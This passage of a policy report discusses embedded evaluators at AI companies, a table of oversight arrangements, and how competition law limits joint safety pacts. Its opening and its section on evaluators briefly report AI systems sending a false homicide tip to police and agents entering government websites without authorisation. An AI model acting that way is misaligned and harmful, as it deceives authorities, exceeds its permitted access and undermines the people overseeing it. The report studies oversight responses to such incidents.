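Officials have already treated incident reporting as compulsory. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had improperly interacted with government websites. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the task force responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm. If a company refused, that would test whether the government had a law to support this demand.

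### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits occasionally may see only what the company has prepared. Görgen cites reports that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers reportedly replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. He also says OpenAI had not noticed its agents entering the websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC until Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. An evaluator who works among the staff has a better chance of hearing employees' warnings early.

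Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October, under terms it set out in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

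Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have more power, because they work for the state, the bank cannot send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct. METR's staff work inside Anthropic by invitation, but they can publish their findings, which bank examiners normally keep confidential.

The table compares the overseers in each arrangement.

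| Arrangement | Who chooses the overseers | What they may see and publish | Power to stop training or a release | What a company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | What members agree to share | None announced | Its part in joint work |
| Standards Authority (planned) | The founding companies' working group is considering candidates | Undecided | None announced | Undecided |
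| White House Accord | Each company hires its auditor | Access unspecified; the auditor reports to the company's board | None for the auditor | No stated penalty; perhaps official goodwill |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Employee-like access; reports with narrow redactions | None announced | Credibility, after a public commitment |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with four organisations | An agreed scope; reports with redactions and possible delays | None announced | Credibility, after a public commitment |

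None of these overseers can halt a dangerous training run, but they can inform people with more power. METR could warn Anthropic's trustees of a danger in time for them to act, and OpenAI's assessors could likewise warn the foundation's safety committee or the two attorneys general. At a company whose founder controls the board, the evaluators would depend more on publicity.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, and auditing. The law would also pace AI development more generally and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could prevent a company from dismissing its evaluators after an unwelcome report.

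He also described how good practices can spread without a law or an agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the leading company sets the example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which encourages others to race too, and that even Anthropic's standards remain far too low.

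### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

Competition law does not prevent a company from copying a rival's safety practice or deciding on its own to slow down, but it may prohibit companies from agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an illegal "output restriction".

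Customers can lose a great deal from such an agreement even if the developers' motive is honest. Suppose a new generation of models would cut the price of a task from $10 to $6, and customers buy one billion of these tasks a month. If the developers jointly delay the new models for six months, customers pay an extra $24 billion. The developers also save the cost of competing, so a cartel that cared nothing about safety might choose the same delay.

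Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint standard against the harm to competition, so common tests for dangerous capabilities have a reasonable chance of being upheld. An agreement to pause development is harder to defend. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule forbidding its members to bid against one another on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

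Exchanging plans is risky because companies that know when their rivals will release their next models can all delay their own without promising to. In the race model, teams also often take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. An independent evaluator could instead check each company's plans and report only whether the company was keeping the rules. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and must not carry either company's plans to the other.

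Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, does not expect the companies to need an exemption. He points out that airlines may share sensitive information for safety, and the Obama administration confirmed that companies may share information to defend against cyberattacks. These are good precedents for reporting incidents and describing dangerous behaviour in models, but weaker ones for a joint limit on the rate of progress, the part of his plan that Amodei thinks needs the government to "mediate or at least enable" it.

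In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation between AI companies from competition law. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer does not stop states or private parties from suing. If Congress set the pace itself, companies would only have to obey the law and would not need an agreement with one another. Rivals can generally lobby together for such a law, even when they could not legally agree on the same limit in private.

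Government supervision can also protect joint rules. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to commission rates that members of the New York Stock Exchange had fixed, because Congress had put the rates under the SEC's supervision. The Standards Authority can't expect similar protection for now, because its founders decided to proceed without government oversight.

An antitrust exemption seemed unlikely in September. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, would not prejudge the matter. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. Ferguson later joined the leadership of the task force that oversees the Accord, so the companies now have to discuss their common safeguards with him.

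### Whether joint rules protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made the same accusation more bluntly, calling the leading laboratories' plan "a cartel by another name". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should serve.

Standards have protected established companies before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. Plastic pipe may have been dangerous in a fire, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that working through a standards body did not by itself exempt the steel makers from competition law.

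Costs can exclude rivals even if the vote is fair. A set of tests that costs $50 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The companies' best answer is to apply the rules only to the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that OpenAI supports, would require outside audits only of the top laboratories. Amodei also wants companies that comply to remain fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so that those who write the standard cannot escape liability by meeting it.

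Common rules can also hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting that they had. If AI companies agreed on a single set of safeguards, a company with better ones might lose its reason to introduce them. A minimum standard that leaves members free to do more would avoid this.

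The Standards Authority could address much of Gomez's complaint by charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving smaller developers, customers and the public enough seats to outvote its founders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to accept tests they had voted against. If the founders keep a majority, a developer such as Cohere could avoid the rules while its models were weak. Once it caught up, it would have to follow rules written by its largest competitors.
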